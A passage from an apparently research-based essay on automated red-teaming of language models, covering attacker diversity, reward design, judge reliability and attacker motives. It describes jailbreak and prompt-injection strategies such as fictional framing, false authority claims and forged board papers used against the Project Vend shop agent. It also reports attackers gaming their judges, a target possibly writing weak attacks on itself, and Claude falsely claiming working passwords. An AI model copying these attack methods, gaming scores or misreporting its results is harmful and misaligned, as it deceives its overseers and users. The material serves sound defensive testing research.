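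Perez and colleagues compared their trained attackers' questions with questions that paid human adversaries had written. With the strongest of the three penalties they tried, the trained attacker's questions were about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to draw an offensive reply. But 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the trained attackers' questions. They concluded that human and automated attackers find different failures and complement each other.

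Training several attackers separately doesn't recreate a crowd, because attackers that start from the same model have much more in common than 20 strangers do. Tava's three original runs used different random seeds and ended with different mixes of attacks, but fiction and hypothetical questions were the most common kind of successful attack at the end of all three.

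## What variety in attacks means and how to restore it

A developer can counter diversity collapse by rewarding the attacker for variety, but must first decide what counts as variety. Two attacks can differ in wording, meaning, strategy or the failure they expose. Strategy means the kind of attack, such as role play or a false claim of authority. Two attacks expose the same failure if a single repair would stop both.

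Suppose a shop's AI assistant can issue refunds. An automated attacker writes five messages asking for refunds on a kettle, a tent, a lamp, a bicycle and a pair of shoes. The messages have few words in common, but all five falsely claim that a manager has approved the refund. If the shop makes the assistant check approvals against its records, all five stop working.

Another attacker writes five similarly worded messages about the same kettle. One claims a manager's approval, one says the parcel never arrived, one gives someone else's order number, one sets up a role play, and one points the assistant to a product review with a hidden instruction. The shop would probably need several repairs to stop them all. The kettle messages are therefore more useful to a tester, but the messages about five products would probably score higher on the usual measures of variety.

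### What the usual measures miss

Self-BLEU, the standard measure of variety in wording, is based on how many short runs of words in one attack also appear in the others. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* uses runs of two to five words. A lower score means more variety, but an attacker can lower its score by swapping in synonyms because Self-BLEU doesn't detect paraphrases.

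Embedding distance, which Tava used, is meant to measure how much two texts differ in meaning. If a and b are the embeddings (lists of numbers) of two attacks, the distance between them is usually 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|), which is close to 0 when the meanings are similar. But a change of topic also moves the embedding, so an attack about a tent and one about a bicycle can look varied even if they use the same trick. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that variety in embeddings does not guarantee variety in attack style or type of harm.

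Averaging the distances can also hide a large loss of variety. Suppose the distance between two attacks is 0 if they are of the same kind and 1 if they are of different kinds. If an attacker uses k kinds equally often, the average distance between randomly chosen attacks is 1 − 1/k. An attacker that went from 100 kinds to 10 would lose 90% of its strategies, but its score would fall only from 0.99 to 0.90, or about 9%.

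Strategy labels come closer to what a tester needs, but they depend on which labels are on the list. Tava used a program that compared each successful attack with seven short descriptions and chose the nearest, and no person checked the results. An attack that combined two strategies got only one label. The program could also label an attack "other" but never did, so either the attacker found nothing new or the program couldn't recognise it.

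Very fine labels overstate variety. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) treats each distinct sequence of phases in a hacking attempt as a separate strategy. By this count, GPT‑4o mini used 98 strategies in 100 runs against the same target. The same phases in a different order count as a new strategy, so the total is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the model exploited.

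None of these measures directly captures which failures the attacks expose. One test is to train the target to refuse one attacker's attacks, then try a second attacker's attacks on it. If the second attacker's attacks still work, they probably exploit a failure that the training didn't repair.

### More randomness, same story

The simplest remedies are meant to keep the attacker's choice of words unpredictable. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on an attacker they trained with GRPO against GPT‑4.1. Both act on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the next token is.

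When the attacker's average entropy drops too low, one remedy adds a bonus for entropy in its first five tokens, which tend to determine its strategy. The other rescales the training updates so that those raising entropy balance those lowering it. The team trained three attackers, one with each remedy and one with neither, then had each write eight attacks per harmful request.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Balanced updates |
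| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that succeeded | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Word overlap (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both diversity scores and lowered the attacker's success rate by about ten percentage points. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found much the same strategy throughout. With no remedy or with balanced updates, the attacker almost always presented its request as research for a thriller or crime novel. With the bonus, it also used documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work, but it still put the request inside a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. A bonus 50% larger made the attacks incoherent.

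Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to the reward. They suggest rewarding new strategies directly or giving the attacker different strategies to follow during training, but they tried neither. They based their finding about strategy on their own reading of the attacks rather than a count.

### Paying for novelty

A novelty reward encourages the attacker to write attacks unlike its earlier ones. In the version that *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming* introduced, the training program stores every attack and gives each new one a larger bonus the less it overlaps with the stored attacks in wording and in embedding. An attack that the attacker keeps repeating gets a smaller bonus each time, which trains the attacker to try different ones. Against small models, attackers trained this way succeeded at least about as often as ordinary ones, and their attacks scored as more varied.

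Later tests were less encouraging. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that a novelty-rewarded attacker produced no successful attacks on Gemma 2B, a small model with safety training. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) grouped successful attacks by embedding. Compared with rewarding only success, the novelty reward raised the number of groups among 1,024 attacks from three to four and lowered the success rate from 92% to 37%. Both teams were comparing the novelty reward with their own methods, so they may not have tuned it as carefully.

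Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, also found that attacks rewarded for novelty scored as varied on the diversity measures but looked "fairly uniform to the human eye". An attacker rewarded for a high diversity score can learn to raise the score without finding new strategies.

### Choosing goals before writing attacks

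Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, separated the choice of a goal from the writing of an attack. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists many goals, such as making the target add a link to its answer, and writes a yes-or-no question to check each one. It can also extract goals from attacks that people wrote earlier.
2. The attacker receives one goal and a simple example attack, and writes its own version. It earns more if the attack succeeds and stays fairly close to the example. The examples differ from goal to goal, which helps to keep the attacks different too.
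3. The training program asks for a different attack on the same goal, until the attacker has written five.
4. From the second attack onwards, the reward also depends on how far the attack's style differs from that of the most similar earlier attempt.

The program multiplies the parts of the reward, so a successful attack that copies an earlier one receives almost no reward. It also penalises length, because the attacker could otherwise seem original by adding irrelevant text.

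To measure style, the program removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. If φ is the embedding and P projects it onto the directions in which the goals differ, the style is φ − φP. In the shop example, this should remove much of the difference between a kettle and a tent and leave the claim they share, that a manager gave approval.

The table gives results for jailbreaks of GPT‑4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Results for the trained attackers are also averaged over three training runs.

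| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Style diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, with an example | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded only for success | 96% | 0.05 |
| Novelty reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| Generated goals, one attack each | 89% | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, series of attacks, style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method kept most of the success and gained far more variety than the novelty reward did. But it was trained on the same style measure that the table reports, which gave it an advantage.

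The attacker also lost much of its initial variety in goals. In the jailbreak tests, it earned a reward both for meeting its assigned goal and for drawing any reply that a general harm detector flagged. It mostly learned to trigger the detector, and the versions that wrote a series of attacks met their assigned goals only 3% of the time. In a separate test of indirect prompt injection, where meeting the goal was the only measure of success, the full method succeeded 35% of the time.

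### A grid of strategies

In quality-diversity search, designers specify the variety they want in advance. In Rainbow Teaming, a well-known version, they draw up a grid with attack styles along one side and topics along the other. The program takes an attack from the grid and has a language model rewrite it for another cell. The new attack replaces the one already in that cell if it works better. The program compares attacks only within a cell, so it can keep a moderately successful role-play attack even if translation attacks work better.

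This method lets a developer directly control how varied the attack strategies are, but only within the strategies its designers thought of. Kwon and colleagues make this criticism, and also note that such methods rely on a language model that never learns from its successes. In their tests, Rainbow Teaming succeeded 66% of the time and produced 33 groups of attacks.

*OpenRT* (2026), a comparison of many attack methods, gave Rainbow Teaming a diversity score below 0.001 because it produced almost identical text for different requests. The two studies used different setups and measures, so their figures aren't comparable, but they show how little one can learn about a method from a single diversity score. *OpenRT* also found that more varied attacks didn't always succeed more often. One method with a low diversity score succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT‑5.2, while a more varied one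 succeeded 11% of the time.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks aim to produce every good attack, with better ones appearing more often. The attacker learns to write each attack x with probability

π(x) = R(x) / Z

where R(x) is the reward and Z is the total reward of all possible attacks. An attack with half the reward of the best one should appear half as often, whereas ordinary training might almost eliminate it.

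Lee and colleagues trained an attacker this way by minimising

(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

which is zero when the attack has the right probability. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so the program has to learn an estimate of Z as it goes.

Sampling in proportion to reward doesn't guarantee variety, because it depends on how the developer defines the reward. Lee and colleagues used roughly R(x) = s(x)^(1/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ), where s is the judge's score and π₀ is the starting model. When γ is 1, this gives the same optimum as the usual objective with log s as the reward. Suppose two attacks score 0.6 and 0.5 and are equally likely under the starting model. Sampling will then produce the first 1.2 times as often as the second if β is 1, about six times as often if β is 0.1, and about 80 million times as often if β is 0.01.

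In the team's experiments, the network lost either much of its variety or much of its success, depending on β. They added a second stage, in which the program collects all the attacks that scored well during training and trains a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate them equally. This took under 5% of the training time and raised the success rate against Gemma 2B from 12% to 85%.

Stable-GFlowNet, which Kwon and colleagues published in May 2026, avoids estimating Z by comparing two attacks at a time. For attacks a and b, it minimises

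[log(π(a)/π(b)) − log(R(a)/R(b))]²

and Z cancels. It also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since the difference may be noise from the target or the judge. Finally, it gives no reward to attacks that contain very improbable tokens, because judges sometimes give gibberish a moderate score and the attacker can learn to produce more of it.

Stable-GFlowNet's 1,024 attacks fell into 134 groups, compared with about 18 for the earlier kind of network, and 93% of the attacks succeeded. In separate runs that added the changes one at a time, the largest gain came from replacing the usual penalty for departing from the starting model with the gibberish filter, which raised the number of groups from 14 to 67. Comparing pairs then raised it to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121.

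The count of 134 depends on how similar two attacks must be to share a group, and the groups may reflect topics more than strategies. Lee and colleagues' examples are mostly plain requests for help with different kinds of wrongdoing, and they left jailbreaks for future work. Kwon and colleagues tested a similar setup on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Neither result shows how many strategies such an attacker would find against a large, well-defended agent.

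Kwon and colleagues also ran the refusal-training test, which is better evidence that the attackers exposed different failures. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 22.5% of the time against a target trained to refuse the older network's attacks, while the older network succeeded only 0.03% of the time against a target trained to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's. The newer attacks seem to have exposed the weaknesses that the older ones found and others besides, although a target that had simply learned to refuse more often could produce a similar result.

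Stable-GFlowNet succeeded only 0.75% of the time against the target trained on its own attacks, which says little about any weaknesses it never found.

### Do automated attackers invent or recombine?

Attacks can be varied even if they all combine known ideas. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms and asked them to design better ones. The algorithms need white-box access to the target. On a model hardened against prompt injection, the best new algorithms succeeded in every test case, while the best published one reached 82% after automatic tuning.

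The agents made most of their progress by combining parts of existing algorithms and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare and were mostly ways to escape when a search got stuck. Agents that started with only one published algorithm did much worse, even with internet access. The paper treats these results as a lower bound on what such agents can do, because the agents had to run a whole attack to test each idea, while a human researcher could explore more freely.

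Recombination was enough to outperform every published algorithm the researchers tested. But an attacker that mainly recombines is limited by the ideas it starts with. GPT‑Red's fake chain of thought suggests that training can sometimes take an attacker beyond those ideas. People also borrow most of their methods, but they may know things that no library of attacks contains, such as how a particular shop's staff approve refunds.

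### Knowing why an attack failed

An attacker can also fail to use information it has. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, split the attack loop into two jobs, explaining why an attack failed and writing the next one. Each job could go to the target, in the session where it had just faced the attack, or to a separate session of the same model. The team tested agents on simulated business tasks and counted an attack as successful if the harmful action took place.

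| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate session | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% |

The target was the better critic, probably because it still had the instructions, observations and reasoning that had led it to resist. When the researchers removed the reasoning, success fell by 6 to 17 percentage points. An outsider would normally lack this information. OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent had a similar advantage over outsiders.

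The target was much worse at writing attacks on itself, even when it had just explained what went wrong. Refusals rose from 13.9% to 47.8% of tasks, but they don't fully explain the decline. In one setup the target refused only 3.6% of the time, yet success against direct misuse fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the target may have deliberately written weak attacks, but acknowledge that their evidence can't establish a motive.

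When an attacker stops producing new kinds of attack, a tester should therefore check whether its safety training is limiting it. But removing that training may not be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that several models altered to stop refusing were much weaker attackers than ordinary models trained to attack.

### When attacker and target come from one model

Developers often build an attacker from the model it will attack, or from a closely related one. If both were trained on the same data, the attacker may never try the attacks that the target hasn't learned to resist. The target would then pass the test because the attacker never tried those attacks. A judge built from the same model could make this worse by failing to flag harmful responses.

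A shared origin can also help, since the attacker may be able to predict how the target tends to reason. Kang and colleagues used the same model as attacker and target in each comparison, and the attacks still succeeded 63.2% of the time in the most effective arrangement. Any shared blind spots didn't protect the target from every attack. But the study didn't compare these attackers with ones built from unrelated models, so it can't show which failures they missed.

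Using another company's model as the attacker may not make attacks more varied. In *Claudini*, the two best agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, independently found the same algorithmic idea. But two runs with Claude Opus 4.6 on a different task produced very different algorithms, so the model isn't the only influence. Lee and colleagues found that many attacks developed against one model also worked on others, and suggested that similar training data or safety methods could give models the same weaknesses. Similar training could also cause attacker models to miss the same failures.

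A direct test would run attackers built from two unrelated models, A and B, against targets built from each. If each attacker does relatively worse against the target built from its own model, shared blind spots are a likely explanation. Results on target A alone would be ambiguous, because attacker B might break more of its scenarios simply by being the stronger attacker. Adding human attackers could reveal gaps that both models share.

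### Does more variety cover more of a person's attacks?

Greater variety helps against a strategic adversary only if it adds attacks that a person would use. Suppose people attack a system in ten ways. One automated attacker uses four of those ways, and another uses three of them plus nine that no person would try. The first covers more of the danger, although the second has three times as many strategies.

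Perez and colleagues' most varied attacker matched people on diversity but found different failures. None of the later diversity scores compares the attacker's strategies with people's, and Tava says the study did not measure human coverage.

The defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained offers some indirect evidence. Training against their narrow attacker cut the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 18.8% to 4.7%. On a collection of jailbreaks shared online, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. The team suspects that the attacker's narrow range left the defender unprepared for these jailbreaks. But they didn't train another defender against a more varied attacker, so they couldn't show that variety would have helped.

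An experiment could test whether variety improves coverage by training several attackers that succeed equally often but differ in variety. Researchers would make a copy of the target for each attacker and repair it using that attacker's successful attacks, with the same number of attacks for every copy. People who had seen none of those attacks would then try to break each copy. If variety improves coverage, they should succeed less often against the copies repaired with more varied attacks. The researchers would also need to check that those copies still answered harmless requests, since a target that refuses everything would look safe.

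Repairing one more copy using attacks from a separate group of people would show how well one group prepares a target for another, which is a realistic standard for an automated attacker. The experiment could also show which diversity measure best predicts how often people succeed.

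## Reward and motive

The aim premise requires an automated attacker's reward to match what a person wants. A reward is a score that shapes the attacker's policy (how it chooses what to write). A person acts on an incentive, such as money, secrets or amusement.

Rewards change an automated attacker's parameters during training. Once training ends, the attacker keeps the behavior it has learned, however its attacks score. A human adversary's incentive still guides their choices during the attack. For example, a fraudster who can't get a refund from a shop's AI assistant may notice that it gives out discount codes and take those instead.

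### The argument from missing motive

This difference is the basis of an argument against relying on automated attackers:

1. Training makes an attacker favour whatever its judge scores highly.
2. The judge's score differs from what a real adversary would gain.
3. So the attacker's search favours failures that score well over failures that pay.

The opening premise is hard to dispute because it describes how reinforcement learning works. It is also roughly true of untrained attackers, which use the judge's scores to decide which drafts to keep.

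The conclusion follows only if the judge ranks attacks in a different order than a criminal would. If a judge scored every attack at half its value to a criminal, the automated attacker would still look for the same failures as the criminal. But suppose one attack makes a shop's AI assistant swear and another gets a $200 refund. A judge that checks for offensive language gives the first attack 1 and the second 0, while a fraudster would prefer the refund.

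Most trained attackers have learned from judges of roughly this kind. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker trained on a general content-safety judge may draw out only profanity, even if the judge can recognise other harms.

### High scores for worthless attacks

Sometimes the highest-scoring attack is useless. Nasr and colleagues tested the defence StruQ by trying to make the target produce a chosen phrase. Their attacker could write both the phrase and the text around it, and its reward depended on how likely the target was to produce the phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but revealed nothing about the defence.

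Padmakumar and colleagues saw something similar when they trained an attacker with the single goal of getting malware. The program checking the replies looked only for computer code, since no simple program can tell whether code is malicious. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a script for security purposes. It received code and a full reward, but the code would have been of little use to a criminal.

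Jailbreak research had this problem for years, whether people or programs designed the attacks. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), early studies often counted a reply as a success if it didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked at what the replies contained. One published method, which translated requests into Scots Gaelic, reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT‑4. When the team tried to reproduce the result, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

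They proposed a score that also depends on how useful the reply seems:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but offers nothing specific or convincing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

The team then compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the check for refusal phrases overrated replies by an average of 0.48, while the new score overrated them by 0.01. The check's ranking of the 17 jailbreak methods also tended to reverse the human ranking, with a correlation of −0.39 between the two. An attacker trained on that check could therefore have learned to prefer jailbreaks that people found less useful.

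A convincing answer can still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured correctness by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (B − J) / B

where B is the original model's accuracy and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. For PAIR, the automated attacker that rewrites a request until the target complies, the tax on one model reached 91%. That model normally answered about 94% of the questions correctly, so its accuracy fell to about 8%. Other jailbreaks cost almost nothing, and the team found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how good the answers were. A tester who knew only the success rates couldn't have told which attacks a criminal would want.

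Better judges have solved part of the problem. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), a keyword check wrongly flagged 53.2% of the replies that human experts considered safe, while a judge based on GPT‑4 wrongly flagged 4.8%. But a capable judge can still mistake harmful-looking text for help with a harmful request. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues sorted failed jailbreaks into refusals and answers that were irrelevant, unhelpful or incorrect. For example, one reply to a request about physical assault discussed assault on the internet. They found that a widely used GPT‑4 judging method overstated success by 27% on average, though the target models were old.

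Judges also differ on what counts as harm. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) had five recent models judge the same 6,840 attempts. One labeled 20.0% harmful and another 66.5%. The study counted a jailbreak only if at least four of the five agreed, which makes the final count more conservative. During the attacks, however, a separate fast scorer guided the search, so the attacker was still looking for attempts that scored highly with that scorer.

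The newest evidence weakens the argument when the attacker wants information. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, mostly with biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but Claude Opus 4.6, with the most time to reason, lost only 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had compared three Llama models and found no smaller loss in the more capable ones. The later study used stronger models. It also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

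If a capable target usually answers well once it complies, a judge that detects compliance comes close to measuring what the attacker gains. This may be less true of longer tasks. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals by an average of 40% on an agent task.

For agents, a program can check whether the harmful action took place, but someone still has to decide which actions to check for.

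### What contests pay people to find

People in contests also work for a score. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran had $20,000 in prizes. Entrants earned 5,000 points for beating a challenge, minus one point for each token they used. The top seven won cash prizes, from $8,000 for first place to $250 for seventh. The entrant with the shortest successful attack on a challenge also held a $200 prize, which another entrant could take by finding a shorter one.

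An entrant gained 20 points for removing 20 tokens from a working attack and nearly 5,000 for beating another challenge, so the ranking mainly rewarded beating as many challenges as possible. The $200 prizes instead paid people to keep refining attacks on challenges they had already beaten. The organisers meant the penalty for length to encourage new ideas.

A criminal has different priorities from those the contest rewarded. Short text can be easier to hide in a product review, but a fraudster would probably accept a longer attack that worked more often. In the contest, an attack had to work only once, and it earned the same points whether the agent sent a harmless email or gave away something valuable.

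Larger prizes don't remove this mismatch. The $300,000 that AI companies put up for Gray Swan's autumn 2026 contest may persuade skilled people to spend more time on it, but the organisers still choose the scenarios. Kahn reports that the relaunched platform also offers training certificates and a route for top performers into real testing work. People who want that work have a reason to impress Gray Swan, so they may try different attacks from those they would try if they wanted to rob a company.

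So the argument also applies to people in contests, whose motive is to win the contest. When human and automated attackers work towards the same preset goals, comparing them can't show how either would do against a target they could profit from.

### What attackers have wanted in practice

Attackers outside contests have wanted quite different things. The unpaid people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed were mostly curious or having fun.

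Criminals and states have treated the model as a means to other ends, such as extortion and spying. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it. The ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000, more than the whole prize fund of Gray Swan's contest. In November 2025, the company described a spying campaign against about 30 organisations by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, which got into a small number of them.

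In both cases the attackers had to get Claude to do things it was meant to refuse, but a harmful reply alone was of no use to them. The criminal needed data that a victim would pay to keep private, and the spies needed working access. Anthropic reported that Claude sometimes told the spies it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work. A judge reading those replies might have counted the attacks as successful even though the spies had gained nothing.

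Judging an attack by its first harmful reply can also make it look less serious than it is. Each reply in a long operation may seem fairly harmless even though the operation ends in extortion.

### The vending machines

AI-run vending machines allow a rare comparison between what people sought for themselves and what an automated attacker sought on instruction. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs, which helped run the shop, later supplied the vending machine that GPT‑Red attacked at OpenAI.

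The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. But it gave out numerous discount codes when customers pressed it, and let other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. A judge looking for harmful content would have passed Claudius even though the shop was losing money.

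The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%. However, Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the staff turned to other tactics. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price to profit from the difference. One person convinced Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that a human employee was the new chief executive.

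Anthropic then let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try the shop. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025, republished by To Vima) describes how one reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine. It then announced a free-for-all meant to last a day. A colleague cited a fake company rule and got it to stop charging altogether. When Anthropic installed the newer version with its AI manager, the same reporter produced forged board papers that suspended the manager's powers, and everything became free again.

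GPT‑Red's three goals were chosen before OpenAI's test began. GPT‑Red received a description of OpenAI's office vending machine and a simulated copy to practise on, where it could see the agent's actions. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three goals.

| Attackers | Who chose the goals | What they obtained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic staff, first phase | The staff | Discount codes, free items, metal cubes below cost |
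| Anthropic staff, second phase | The staff | A false vote count accepted, a colleague announced as chief executive |
| *Wall Street Journal* journalists | The journalists | All prices cut to zero twice, a free PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish |
| GPT‑Red | OpenAI | An expensive item cut to $0.50, a new item worth over $100 offered for $0.50, another customer's order cancelled |

Two of GPT‑Red's goals closely match what people had already obtained. Getting the machine to order something expensive and sell it for almost nothing is much like getting a free PlayStation. OpenAI compares its machine with Project Vend, so its researchers probably knew what customers had tried there. If so, those customers in effect helped choose GPT‑Red's goals.

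Unlike the other goals, cancelling someone else's order brings the attacker no obvious gain unless they want the same item, and neither Anthropic nor Stern reports anyone trying it. A list that testers write in advance can therefore include harms that playful customers never try.

People changed their goals as they learned what the shop would do. The craze for metal cubes began when one employee jokingly asked for one and Claudius agreed to stock them. The reporter who faced a stricter manager tried to undermine the manager's authority. GPT‑Red might also have forged board papers if that had helped it get a cheap item, since its goals didn't dictate its methods, but it had no reason to look for a fourth goal.

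The cases also show that a motive doesn't guarantee persistence. Anthropic brought in the journalists after its own staff had largely stopped testing Claudius, perhaps because the novelty had worn off. Novelty doesn't affect how long an automated attacker keeps testing. The journalists also weren't thieves, and the newspaper returned the PlayStation, but someone who wanted to resell consoles would have had a reason to ask for more.

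This isn't a controlled comparison, because the shops used different models and safeguards. Anthropic says the newsroom's version of Claude had fewer guardrails than the one it offers to users. GPT‑Red could practise on a simulation, while the journalists had to experiment on the real shop. The cases are therefore better evidence of what each side looked for than of which was stronger.

### Can a developer specify a motive?

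A defender of automated attackers can reply that a motive matters only through the goals and effort it produces, and that a developer can specify both. An automated attacker told to get a $100 item for $0.50 can pursue that goal without wanting the item. If it searches as hard as a thief, it should find the same failures. GPT‑Red's success against a live machine supports this reply, since it achieved every goal on its list without gaining anything.

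An automated attacker's effort is easier to specify than its goals. A developer can set a large query budget and let the attacker shift its effort to whatever looks promising. To specify the goals, the developer has to know what someone might want from the system.

One way to avoid this is to reward the attacker's gain directly. For a vending machine, the reward could be the market value of the goods obtained minus the price paid, so an item worth $100 that sells for $0.50 would earn $99.50. This rule would cover discount codes, free consoles and cheap gold bars without anyone listing them, but not a cancelled order or stolen customer data. The simulation would also have to be accurate, or the attacker could learn to exploit accounting errors, for example by "buying" valuable goods that no supplier could deliver.

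Another way is to build an attacker that can take on any goal someone describes. Padmakumar and colleagues, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, trained a small model to do this:

1. A larger model reads a goal in plain English. It writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise a request, and five yes-or-no questions for checking whether a reply achieves the goal.
2. The attacker receives the goal, one example and one kind of disguise, and writes an attack.
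3. The target replies, and a judge model answers the five questions.
4. The attacker earns 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 if its output contains no usable attack.

A tester can enter a new goal without retraining the attacker. The training goals mostly involved abusive or sexual content, while the new ones mostly involved computer code, including malware. The researchers argue for listing goals explicitly because a developer can then see how well the attacker does on each one.

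On the training goals, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On new goals it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21% before training, and another version reached 38%. The drop from 85% to 29% overstates how badly the skill transferred, because the researchers used a judge model for the training goals and simple checking programs for the new ones. It is fairer to compare each result with the untrained model. Training added 51 percentage points on the training goals and only eight on new ones, or 17 with the other version.

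As the attacker trained on the listed goals, its success on some new goals peaked early and then fell while its success on the listed goals was still rising. This suggests that it was becoming too specialised.

On some new goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker failed every time. The researchers traced this to the written instructions, in which the larger model had changed important details of the goal. The attackers therefore pursued something similar, which the checking program did not count as a success. A tester who saw only the 0% success rate might have concluded that the target was safe from that kind of attack.

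Training on many goals did reduce score-gaming. The researchers found no significant examples in the attacker trained this way, unlike the one that had asked vaguely for a script. A trick that satisfies one checking program is less useful when the questions change with every goal.

These results come from a small model with 8 billion parameters, and larger attackers can do much better. GPT‑Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios in OpenAI's copy of the arena, where the goals were also new to it. More capable attackers therefore seem able to largely overcome the difficulty of pursuing an unfamiliar goal, though they would still test only the goals that someone gave them.

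Language models can also help propose goals, as in the method Beutel and colleagues developed. But a model may not recognise a harm. In the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Current models might catch this, but every business has its own rules, and many aren't written down anywhere a model could read them.

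The reply is therefore strongest for goals that the developer already knows about. To find others, developers can let people with something to gain use the system freely, then make whatever those people obtain a goal for an automated attacker. The attacker can keep searching for other ways to reach each goal long after the people have lost interest. Each new power developers give the system, such as issuing refunds, gives attackers something new to want, so developers will need to repeat the exercise whenever they add one.

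## Training against a population of opponents

An automated attacker with the right goals can still fall out of date, because developers keep changing the systems it attacks. GPT‑Red, for example, finished training before GPT‑5.6 learned to resist it. To prevent this, developers can keep training attacker and defender against each other, but the result depends on which opponents each side trains against. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, helps explain why and offers ways to train against many opponents at once.

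### Best responses and equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Attack and defence are zero-sum if the attacker wants a high success rate and the defender wants a low one. This model leaves out the attacker's costs and private aims, but that can be an advantage. A defender that limits its losses against every available attack is protected whatever the attacker wants, as long as the score counts the harm the attacker is trying to cause.

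*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) defines a pure strategy as one specific way to play and a mixed strategy as a set of probabilities for choosing among pure ones. A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to the other's, so neither can gain by changing alone.

The equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is to play each move at random a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against anyone, while any other mix loses on average to some opponent. For example, someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each will lose to an opponent who always plays paper, since paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%.

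An equilibrium strategy is cautious, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, while a player who noticed the pattern could win every time. Likewise, an attacker trained to do well against all defenders may be weaker against a particular target than an attacker trained on that target alone.

### Why training against the latest opponent can go in circles

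DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses rock-paper-scissors to explain what can go wrong when a program learns only by playing its latest self. A program that prefers rock loses to a new version that prefers paper, which loses to one that prefers scissors, which loses to rock. Each version beats the one before, so training appears to make progress even though the versions are repeating the same cycle.

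Safety training could do the same. Suppose a target learns to refuse role play, so the attacker switches to false claims of authority. The target learns to resist those but gradually forgets how to handle role play, which then works again. A developer who tested each release only against the newest attacker would see repeated success and miss the return of the old failure.

Training against a mixture of all earlier opponents prevents this. Once the mixture contains rock, paper and scissors in equal parts, no single move beats it.

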